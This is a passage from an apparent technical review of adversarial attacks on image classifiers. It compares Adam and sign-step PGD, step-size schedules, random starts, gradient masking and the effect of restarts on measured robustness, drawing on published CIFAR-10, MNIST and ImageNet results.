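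The difference between Adam and sign steps matters most when a pixel overshoots. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel's perturbation is 0.011, and the attack takes sign steps of 0.008. At 0.008 the gradient is positive, so the pixel moves to 0.016. There the gradient is negative, so the pixel moves back, and it alternates between these two values until the attack ends. With Adam, positive and negative gradients mostly cancel in the first moment, while their squares add up in the second. If a gradient alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, the first moment settles at a size of $0.1/1.9 \approx 0.053$ and the square root of the second moment at 1. The pixel then moves by about $\alpha/19$ per step, so it can settle much closer to the best value.

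A whole attack can get caught in such a loop. PGD with fixed-size sign steps has no state apart from the current perturbation, so if it returns to an earlier perturbation and the network is deterministic, it repeats the same sequence forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that this is common when an attack fails. In the simplest case, the nearest point with a higher loss is outside the ball. Clipping holds some pixels at the edge while others jump back and forth across their best value, and the attack alternates between two points on the boundary. The researchers also saw longer cycles, but none in the interior of the ball.

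They used this to save computation. Their version of PGD stores a short code, or hash, computed from the values of each perturbation, and stops when a perturbation recurs. They ran it on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, starting at the original image and allowing up to 1,000 steps of $\epsilon/4$. Robust accuracy was the same as with the full attack on every network. The number of steps fell by between 42% and 96% on ten of the networks and by less than 2% on the other two, where most failed attacks used all 1,000 steps without repeating a perturbation. On one large ImageNet network, the median failed attack was in a cycle after 82 steps, while the median successful attack took three steps.

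Is cycling a reason to use Adam? Doldo and colleagues note that momentum could prevent exact cycles, but they did not test whether this breaks more images. Their other results suggest that the cycles waste far more computation than they cost in attack strength. On seven CIFAR networks with a limit of 500 steps, jumping to a fresh random point whenever a cycle appeared lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. (They also report that fixed sign steps beat APGD, an attack with momentum and an adaptive step size, on five of these seven. Some of the gaps exceed 10 points, which makes a problem with the APGD runs more likely than a real difference between update rules.)

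An Adam attack that returns to an earlier perturbation may not repeat the same steps, because its running averages will usually have changed, so the return alone is not a reason to stop the run. An evaluator using sign steps can often detect early that a run will fail and use the remaining budget elsewhere, but one using Adam has to let every failed run finish or set some other stopping rule.

The running averages also cause trouble at the edge of the ball. Clipping changes the perturbation but not the first moment, so a pixel held at the edge keeps building up momentum in a direction it can't move. Suppose its gradient has been $+1$ for ten steps, then changes to $-1$ because other pixels have moved. A sign step moves the pixel inward at once. With Adam, the first moment stays positive for four more steps, so the pixel moves inward only on the fifth. This delay hardly matters in a 200-step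 attack, but it takes up a fifth of a 20-step attack.

### The evidence for Adam

Uesato and colleagues say they replaced the "vanilla gradient update" with Adam because Adam "tends to converge faster for this problem", but they show no comparison. A vanilla update uses the raw gradient, while most PGD implementations use its sign, so their claim is not about Adam versus sign steps. Faster convergence also need not mean a stronger attack, since a slower optimiser may succeed on the same images if it gets enough steps.

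In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) write that they "consistently found" Adam to give a stronger attack than the sign of the gradient. The paper proposes training networks so that their loss is nearly linear around each training image. It makes the claim about Adam only as a remark, but its results include both kinds of attack. On 12 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 0.9 to 4.0 points lower under the attack with Adam than under the attack with sign steps.

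Those differences are weak evidence about the optimiser. The attack with sign steps took 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$, just enough to cross the ball once. The attack with Adam took 200 steps from each of 20 random starts, or up to 4,000 steps for each image. It also maximised the margin loss, which Qin and colleagues had found more effective than the cross-entropy that sign attacks of this kind normally use. Any of these changes could account for a gap of a few points.

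Gowal and colleagues make the most careful claim. In their experience, Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size, but sign steps were more efficient in some cases, for example on networks with saturating activation functions such as the sigmoid. Their paper also has no table comparing the two. They add that Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions, which overstates what that paper reports. The three papers aren't independent evidence, because all of them come from DeepMind and have Pushmeet Kohli as an author.

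The exception for saturating activations fits the arithmetic above, although Gowal and colleagues don't explain it. The slope of a sigmoid at an input of 20 is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. If a pixel's gradient is that small, Adam's first step is $0.17\alpha$, while a sign step is still $\alpha$. Saturation can also slow Adam later in a run. When a pixel enters a flat region, the large second moment left by its earlier gradients makes its steps smaller, just as one inherited from an earlier restart does.

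Other measurements by Gowal and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how much Adam can add. They searched over optimisers, losses and step sizes for the strongest ordinary PGD attack on two networks from public leaderboards, using the same number of steps and restarts as the leaderboard's own PGD result. The search lowered robust accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03% on the MNIST network and from 45.21% to 45.18% on the CIFAR-10 network. They don't say which optimiser worked best, but the search included their recommended Adam settings, so Adam gained at most 0.6 points over the existing attack on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Both networks were adversarially trained, so the difference could be larger on a network with badly masked gradients.

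One update rule may not be best everywhere. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, with the optimiser and the random start as separate choices, and recombines them into 576 attacks. In tests on seven datasets, the benefit of a component depended on the dataset, the threat model, the robustness of the network and the other components in the attack.

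Sheatsley and colleagues, however, use Adam slightly differently from Uesato and colleagues. They describe their l-infinity attacks as reducing the gradient to its signs before passing it to the optimiser. Every nonzero input to Adam is then $+1$ or $-1$, so for a pixel whose gradient is never zero, the second moment is always 1 and the update is a running average of recent signs. This still damps oscillation but discards the relative sizes of successive gradients. A paper that reports "PGD with Adam" should specify which version it used.

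The work of Tao and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They point out that sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, and they prove convergence on such problems for a new optimiser that divides the momentum by a running measure of the momentum's size. But the loss of a neural network can have many local maxima, and an optimiser that converges may still settle at a low one. They also aimed mainly for adversarial examples that transfer, meaning that examples made on one network also fool others. A method can be good at this without giving a tighter estimate of the first network's robustness.

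A fair test would run Adam and sign steps on the same networks, with the same loss, starting points and number of steps, tune the step-size schedule separately for each, and compare the resulting robust accuracy. Until someone publishes such a test, an evaluator with enough computation can run both attacks and count an input as broken if either succeeds. The combined robust accuracy can't be higher than the robust accuracy under the stronger attack alone.

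### Step sizes and schedules

Some of the improvement people credit to Adam may come from the step-size schedule they use with it. Qin and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 for the first 100 steps, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, which is the schedule Gowal and colleagues recommend, applied to 200 steps. Qin and colleagues say that reducing the step size helps most when the gradients are obfuscated, and Gowal and colleagues say that a schedule can offset some of the weakness from obfuscation. Neither paper compares the same attack with and without the schedule.

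Reducing the step size helps sign steps as well. In the earlier example, a pixel jumped between 0.008 and 0.016 around a best value of 0.011. If the step size drops to 0.0008, the pixel will end up jumping between two values within 0.0008 of the best one. Gowal and colleagues found that attacks with sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step size of around $\epsilon/10$ were "always sub-optimal" on the networks they had tested over the previous year. This finding applies to the combination, so the fixed step size may explain the weakness as much as the sign function does.

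Using these numbers requires knowing their pixel scale. Gowal and colleagues give $\epsilon$ as 0.3 for MNIST and as 0.031 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so their pixels run from 0 to 1. Qin and colleagues also write $\epsilon$ as 8/255 but don't state the scale of the step size. On a 0-to-255 scale, the steps in their schedule would add up to only about 10.6 units, less than the 16 a pixel needs to cross a ball of radius 8. The 0-to-1 scale is therefore more plausible. Uesato and colleagues use the 0-to-255 scale for $\epsilon$ and for clipping, so an evaluator who runs their code with a step size from one of the other papers has to convert that step size first.

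On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.1 is a third of $\epsilon$ for MNIST, but it is more than three times $\epsilon$ for CIFAR-10 and more than six times $\epsilon$ for ImageNet at 4/255. With $\epsilon = 0.031$ the ball is 0.062 wide. A first Adam step crosses the whole of it if

$$0.1\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+10^{-8}} \ge 0.062,$$

which holds for any gradient larger than about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. For pixels above that threshold, as noted earlier, the random start affects the rest of the search only through the gradients at the starting point. (Adam's averages retain the sizes of those gradients for a while, as well as their signs, so two runs that reach the same point may still separate later. With sign steps they would be identical from then on.)

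If the loss is almost linear across the ball, the gradient signs are nearly the same everywhere, so the first step takes all restarts to almost the same point. If the loss is jagged near the original image, the signs differ between random starts, and the first step sends them to different corners of the ball.

The steps stay large for the first half of the run. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign stays at the edge of the ball, and one whose gradient reverses for long enough crosses to the other side. Only pixels with conflicting gradients move little enough to stay in between. A pixel needs about seven steps to cross the ball at a step size of 0.01, while at 0.001 the last 50 steps are not quite enough to cross it once. The schedule therefore begins with a coarse search among the corners of the ball and ends with small adjustments around the best region it has reached.

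## Why can a random start escape gradient masking near the original input?

A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading but the gradients farther out in the ball are not. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training a network on single-step attacks can produce this situation. Uesato and colleagues cite that paper as their reason for starting PGD at a random perturbation. But Tramèr and colleagues tested the random step in attacks that compute a single gradient, so their results are much weaker evidence about an attack with 100 steps.

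### What single-step training does to the gradient

Adversarial training is meant to lower the highest loss in the ball around each training image. If it uses FGSM, it actually lowers the loss at one point in the ball, the one FGSM picks. Call the FGSM perturbation $\delta_F$. The loss at that point can be low because the network is robust everywhere in the ball, or because

$$L(x+\delta_F, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y).$$

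In the second case, the gradient at $x$ leads FGSM to a harmless point even though harmful points still exist. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum, and the training objective does not favour the robust solution over it.

They found it in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 16/256. The training attack was Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On an ordinary Inception v3, this step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find, averaged over 1,000 test images. On the adversarially trained network, it reached only 7%. (The paper says "within 19%" of the optimum, but its argument only makes sense if 19% is the share reached.) The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from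 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, but it hadn't vanished, since it was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10).

To see why, they plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the space around an image. One axis was the sign of the network's own gradient, and the other was an orthogonal direction derived from a second Inception network, whose adversarial examples also fooled the first. The surface curves sharply right next to the image, in what they call curvature artefacts, and the slope there is a poor guide to the surface's larger shape. The plots cover only a few images and two directions out of many thousands, but the error rates are consistent with them. Step-LL perturbations computed on the network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on an ordinary Inception v4 gave 36.3%.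 The network's own perturbations were also weaker against other networks, giving Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Training had both weakened the attack and made the network more resistant to it.

### A random step before the gradient step

If the artefacts are confined to the area around the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues named this attack R+FGSM. With $z$ drawn from a normal distribution and $0 < \alpha < \epsilon$, it computes

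$$x' = x + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big).$$

Every pixel first moves up or down by $\alpha$ at random. The gradient step then moves each pixel by at most $\epsilon - \alpha$, so no pixel ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. The random step always lands on a corner of the ball of radius $\alpha$, whereas the usual PGD start can land anywhere in the ball of radius $\epsilon$.

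The ImageNet experiments used $\alpha = \epsilon/2$, which wastes much of the perturbation budget. If a pixel's random step goes the wrong way, the gradient step only returns it to its original value, so about half the pixels end up unchanged. On a linear loss, R+FGSM would on average raise the loss half as much as FGSM. The table compares error rates with and without the random step, using Step-LL for ImageNet and FGSM for MNIST.

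| Network | Ordinary training: one step | Ordinary training: random step first | Single-step adversarial training: one step | Single-step adversarial training: random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| MNIST, A | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| MNIST, B | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
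| MNIST, B without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| MNIST, C | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| MNIST, D | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. The plain attack raised that error rate by less than five points, and the randomised one raised it by more than 42. The two attacks differ little on ordinary MNIST networks but by 6 to 10 points on ordinary ImageNet networks, and Tramèr and colleagues infer that losses are generally less smooth near the data.

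Network B is the exception among the adversarially trained networks. It uses input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels during training, and the researchers believe this makes the training perturbations more varied. Without the dropout layer, the same architecture has the largest gap of all the MNIST networks.

Computing a second gradient after moving away from the original image gives most of the same benefit as a random step. Tramèr and colleagues also ran a two-step version of Step-LL that began at the original image. It raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 to 58.3%, compared with 64.8% for the random step, and on Inception ResNet v2 it did better than the random step (41.6% against 37.5%). A PGD attack with dozens of steps computes gradients away from the original image even without a random start. Tramèr and colleagues don't compare long attacks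 with and without one.

The random step does not always remove the masking. On the adversarially trained MNIST network C, R+FGSM gave an error rate of 17.1%, but plain FGSM examples made on a different network gave 29.3%.

### A one-dimensional example

A single pixel is enough to show how all these attacks can behave. Let $\epsilon = 1$, and suppose the margin loss at perturbation $d$ is

$$L(d) = \begin{cases} d - 0.1 & \text{for } -1 \le d \le -0.1 \\ -d - 0.3 & \text{for } -0.1 < d < 0.1 \\ d - 0.5 & \text{for } 0.1 \le d \le 1. \end{cases}$$

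The network classifies the original input correctly, with a margin of $-0.3$. Every perturbation above 0.5 is adversarial, and the best is $d = 1$, with a margin of 0.5. The loss rises from left to right over 90% of the range and falls only in a narrow strip in the middle that contains the original input.

FGSM from 0 follows the negative slope to $-1$, where the margin is $-1.1$, which is worse for the attacker than doing nothing. PGD with small steps from 0 also goes left, but it stops at the local maximum at $-0.1$, where the margin is $-0.2$ and more steps don't help.

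A uniform random start lands above 0.1 with probability $0.9/2 = 45\%$, and PGD then climbs to 1 and succeeds. The other 55% of starts end at $-0.1$. Most of these begin to the left of the strip, where the gradient points toward 1, but they get stuck at the local maximum before crossing the strip. At least one of five independent starts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.55^5 \approx 95\%$.

The size of R+FGSM's random step also matters, because the step must be long enough to leave the misleading region, but any extra length uses up budget. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the attack computes its gradient inside the strip and fails. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it succeeds whichever direction the random step takes, because even from $-0.2$ the remaining step of 0.8 carries the pixel over the strip to 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it fails half the time, because from $-0.5$ the remaining step of 0.5 only returns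 the pixel to 0.

A large enough step can also escape the masking. Sign steps of a fixed size $s$ from 0 fail for any $s$ between 0.1 and 1.1, because the pixel moves left once and then jumps back and forth. A larger step takes the pixel to $-1$, where the gradient is positive, and the next step carries it right, across the strip. The initial step size that Gowal and colleagues recommend is about $3.2\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10, so in this example sign steps of that size reach $d = 1$ on the second step. Adam crosses on the third because its momentum delays the turn. An attack with their schedule may therefore have less need of a random start than an attack with small, fixed steps.

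### The same question with 3,072 pixels

The 10% chance of starting inside the misleading strip doesn't carry over to real images. In a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, a uniform start changes each value by $\epsilon/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58\epsilon$ in the root-mean-square sense (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The Euclidean distance from the original is then

$$\|\delta_0\|_2 \approx \epsilon\sqrt{n/3} = \epsilon\sqrt{1024} = 32\epsilon,$$

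and it varies by only about $0.26\epsilon$ from one start to the next. A corner of the ball, the farthest point the attack can reach, is $55\epsilon$ away. The probability that a random start changes every value by less than $0.9\epsilon$ is about $10^{-141}$. If the artefacts occupy only a small region around the image, practically every uniform start is outside it. Two independent starts are also about $45\epsilon$ apart, farther from each other than either is from the original.

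Yet such a start barely changes a linear loss, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel, as noted earlier. With gradient $g$, the typical change (one standard deviation) is $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}$. The largest possible increase is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradients. If all 3,072 gradients have the same size, the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{9216}} = \frac{1}{96}.$$

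The ratio is higher when only a few pixels have large gradients. For example, it is 1/30 for 300 pixels of equal influence. In either case, a random start changes where the attack first computes the gradient much more than it changes the starting loss.

The number of useful restarts can look very different in high dimensions as well. Suppose the loss is the average of 3,072 copies of the one-dimensional loss above, one for each pixel. Small steps from the original image take every pixel to $-0.1$, for a margin of $-0.2$. From a random start, about 45% of the pixels reach 1 and the rest stop at $-0.1$, which gives

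$$0.45 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times (-0.2) = 0.115 .$$

The result varies by only about 0.006 between starts, so the first random start almost always succeeds and a second adds almost nothing. If we lower the whole loss by 0.2, adversarial examples still exist, with margins of up to 0.3, but every random start ends near $-0.085$, and no practical number of restarts would find one. Pixels interact in a real network, so it may not behave like either case, and we have to measure how much repeated starts add.

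### Measuring how misleading the gradient is

Qin and colleagues measure how badly the gradient at the original image predicts the loss elsewhere in the ball. Their *local linearity measure* is the largest error of the linear approximation:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

A linear loss has $\gamma = 0$. In the one-dimensional example, linear extrapolation from the gradient at 0 gives a margin of $-1.3$ at $d = 1$, but the actual margin is 0.5, so $\gamma = 1.8$.

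They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps per training example and $\epsilon = 8/255$. $\gamma$ was of order 10 with one or two steps and of order 0.1 with four or more. The loss is cross-entropy, so an error of 10 means misjudging the probability of the true class by a factor of about 22,000, and an error of 0.1 means misjudging it by about 10%. Under a strong attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0.0% robust accuracy, and the other three had about 46%.

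This is a correlation, but Qin and colleagues also intervened on $\gamma$ directly. They trained a network to keep $\gamma$ small, using only two PGD steps to estimate it, and its robust accuracy was 44.5%. Ordinary adversarial training with two steps again gave 0%. Two-step training doesn't always fail, though. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a robust CIFAR-10 network with two steps of $\epsilon/2$ at the same budget.

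A large $\gamma$ means that an attack from the original image may move in the wrong direction. It doesn't show that a random start would fix the problem, because the maximum can occur anywhere in the ball, and the loss may be just as jagged at the random start. Qin and colleagues also estimate the maximum with 50 steps of PGD, so their estimate can be too low if that search gets stuck.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion use a cheaper measure that is closer to the question of random starts. *Gradient alignment* is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a uniform random start:

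$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}([-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n).$$

When the value is near 1, the random start gives the attack almost the same direction as the original image would. When it is near 0, the random start gives an unrelated direction, which may or may not be better.

They tracked this value while training a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Around epoch 23, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone evaluating the network with FGSM alone would have thought its robustness had doubled. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this sudden collapse *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

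In a much smaller network, with one convolutional layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a single filter. After the collapse, this filter resembled a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. On clean images its output was mostly negative. The network's activation function turns negative values into zero, so the filter contributed nothing to the gradient at those positions. Adding uniform noise to the image made nearly half of the outputs positive. The gradient at the original image therefore left out most of this filter's contribution, even though small perturbations affect the filter strongly, while the gradient at a random start included much more of it. When they set the filter's weights to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks, so this may be only one of several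 ways the gradient at the original image becomes misleading.

### Do random starts during training prevent masking?

A random start can be used in adversarial training as well as in attacks on a finished network. Uesato and colleagues write in passing that single-step adversarial training causes gradient masking "unless the adversary initializes to random perturbations", and cite Tramèr and colleagues. This claim is too strong, because Tramèr and colleagues report a counterexample. They trained MNIST network A on R+FGSM examples for 100 epochs. The network then classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

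Two years after Uesato and colleagues, Wong and colleagues got a much better result with a different random start. They drew the start uniformly from the whole ball, took one sign step of size $\alpha$ and clipped the result to the ball. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, FGSM training from the original image gave 0.00% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. A uniform start raised this to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%.

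They describe this as equal to training with PGD, though their own seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% and took 69 minutes instead of 12.

On MNIST, Wong and colleagues could check whether this robustness was another case of masking that PGD fails to detect, because their networks were small enough for exact verification with integer programming. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, their network trained with randomised FGSM was provably robust on 96.8% of test images, while 97.53% withstood PGD. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at most about 0.7% of the images. Verification took too long at $\epsilon = 0.3$ or on larger networks, so the CIFAR-10 result depends on PGD alone.

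Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps in training because training examples have to cover the whole ball. FGSM changes pixels by exactly $\pm\epsilon$, and R+FGSM with $\alpha = \epsilon/2$ changes them by 0 or $\pm\epsilon$, so training never includes the values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with ten-step PGD and moving every finished perturbation to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, essentially the same as the 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the values in between are not necessary.

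Their own explanation is that the random start makes the final perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on the wrong side and don't reach the edge, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. They prove that the mean squared length of the final perturbation in $n$ dimensions is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = n\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right) \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \alpha \le 2\epsilon .$$

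At $\alpha = 0$ this gives the length of the uniform start itself, $\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. At $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ every pixel reaches the edge and the perturbation is as long as FGSM's. The formula fits the results of Wong and colleagues well:

| FGSM training on CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | Step size | Root-mean-square change per pixel | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original image | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |
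| From a uniform start | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| From a uniform start | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| From a uniform start | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |

The last row still has a random start, but its perturbations are as long as those in the first row, and training collapses in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then removed the randomness and kept the shorter length. FGSM from the original image with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start with a step of 10/255 and 36.35% for ordinary FGSM. All three used early stopping, which ends training before a collapse. At this budget, a slightly smaller step works about as well as a random start.

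R+FGSM's perturbations are also shorter than FGSM's, with about 71% of their length when $\alpha = \epsilon/2$. Some of R+FGSM's advantage could come from this rather than from computing the gradient at a better point. Comparing it with a shorter FGSM step from the original image would separate the two effects, but Tramèr and colleagues don't report this comparison. Shortening a step doesn't change its direction, though, and the low similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations on the adversarially trained Inception v3 suggests that direction was a large part of the problem.

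The random start also stops working in training when the perturbation budget grows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the range in which FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. On ImageNet it may even do harm. At 6/255, training with the random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not, although they lacked the resources to repeat this run with other random seeds. Penalising low gradient alignment during training was more reliable. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but it took about three times as much computation as plain FGSM training.

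Later work casts some doubt on the claim that randomness helps only because it shortens the perturbation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) adds random noise to the training image and counts it as part of the image rather than the perturbation. The FGSM step keeps its full length, yet the paper reports that the noise alleviates catastrophic overfitting without early stopping. Noise may therefore also help in another way, perhaps by making the network less sensitive to fine patterns like those the Laplace filter amplified. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, still describes both methods from 2020, the uniform start with a step of 10/255 and the gradient-alignment penalty.

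## How much do repeated random starts lower measured robustness?

Repeated random starts lower robust accuracy by a few percentage points on most adversarially trained networks, and by more than 30 points on some networks with many poor local maxima. The drop depends on how often a random start leads the attack to a misclassified image, which varies a lot between images and between networks.

### The arithmetic of restarts

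Let $p_i$ be the probability that one run of the attack from a random start breaks image $i$. If the network is deterministic, $p_i$ is the share of starting points from which the attack reaches a misclassification. It depends on the loss, the step size and the number of steps as well as on the network. Each run depends only on its own starting point, so $R$ runs break the image with probability

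$$1-(1-p_i)^R .$$

If each random start has probability $p_i = 0.01$ of breaking an image, the attack has an 18% chance of breaking it within 20 starts, 63% within 100 and more than 99.99% within 1,000. If $p_i = 0$, the attack never breaks the image, even if the ball contains adversarial examples.

Even with accurate gradients, $p_i$ can be well below 1. Gowal and colleagues describe a linear classifier with one input and three classes. One wrong class overtakes the true class at the left edge of the permitted range, while the other gets close at the right edge but never overtakes it. The margin loss uses only the higher-scoring wrong class, so half of the random starts lead to the right edge and fail. With two starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-0.5^2 = 75\%$. Restarts therefore help even though the model has no gradient masking.

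For a test set of $N$ images, the expected robust accuracy after $R$ restarts is the average chance of survival:

$$A(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^R .$$

One more restart lowers this by the average of $p_i(1-p_i)^R$. An image adds almost nothing to that average if earlier restarts have almost certainly broken it already, or if its $p_i$ is so small that the next restart will almost certainly fail. The curve therefore flattens when the attack has broken every image it can break, or when the remaining images have tiny $p_i$.

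Suppose that on each of two networks, A and B, half of the images have $p_i = 0.5$. On network A, the other half have $p_i = 0$. On network B, 30% of all images have $p_i = 0$ and the remaining 20% have $p_i = 0.0001$.

| Restarts | Expected robust accuracy, A | Expected robust accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 48.1% |
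| 10,000 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 30.0% |

After 100 restarts, the two differ by 0.2 percentage points, or two images in a test of 1,000. But with more restarts, the attack would eventually succeed on another fifth of B's images.

Some flattening is unavoidable on any network. The quantity $p(1-p)^R$ is largest at $p = 1/(R+1)$, where it is about $1/(eR)$, so the 101st restart can't lower expected robust accuracy by more than 0.37 points, whatever the values of $p_i$. The effect of doubling the number of restarts, or increasing it tenfold, is therefore more informative than the effect of adding one.

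### A hundred thousand starts on one image

Mądry and colleagues ran the best-known restart experiment, using both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, they started PGD from $10^5$ uniformly random points in the ball and ran each one until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final cross-entropy losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

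The distances between the maxima that the runs reached were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss fell by a constant factor toward the middle and then rose again, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. This drop suggests that the maxima were separate rather than points on one flat ridge.

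From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and argued that a network trained to resist it should resist all such attacks. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but said these would be hard to find with first-order methods.

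The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that another uniform start would rarely have helped on those images. All $10^5$ runs used the same kind of attack, so they could all have failed in the same way. In the earlier example with 3,072 identical pixels, every random start also ended at nearly the same loss, even though the ball contained a point with much higher loss. When many pixels each contribute a little, the final losses can be close together because the random differences average out.

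Ten images are also too few to represent a whole test set. In a separate test by Mądry and colleagues, the accuracy of their MNIST network fell from 93.2% with one run to 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 steps each. At least 2.8% of the test images were classified correctly after the single run but misclassified after at least one of the 20. If 3% of images are like this, a random sample of five will include none of them about 86% of the time.

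### Logit pairing

Restarts had a much larger effect on a family of defences that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The last two take little compute because they need no attack during training. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%, and that clean logit pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

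Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested these claims in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Nobody had released networks trained with the two computationally fast methods, so they trained their own, adding Gaussian noise to the images as Kannan and colleagues had done. They attacked 1,000 random test images from each dataset, first with common default settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with the same larger steps and many restarts.

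Budgets and step sizes here are on the 0–255 pixel scale. The MNIST budget was 76.5, equal to the usual 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. The default attack took 40 steps of size 2.55, and the tuned attack took 200 steps of size 50. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes), the budget was $\epsilon = 16$, with 10 steps of size 2 by default and 400 steps of size 4 after tuning. The table gives robust accuracy, which is low on CIFAR-10 partly because the budget is twice the usual one.

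| Dataset and training | Default attack, one start | Tuned attack, one start | Tuned attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% (10,000) |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% (10,000) |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% (10,000) |
| MNIST, adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% (10,000) |
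| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% (100) |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% (100) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% (100) |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% (100) |

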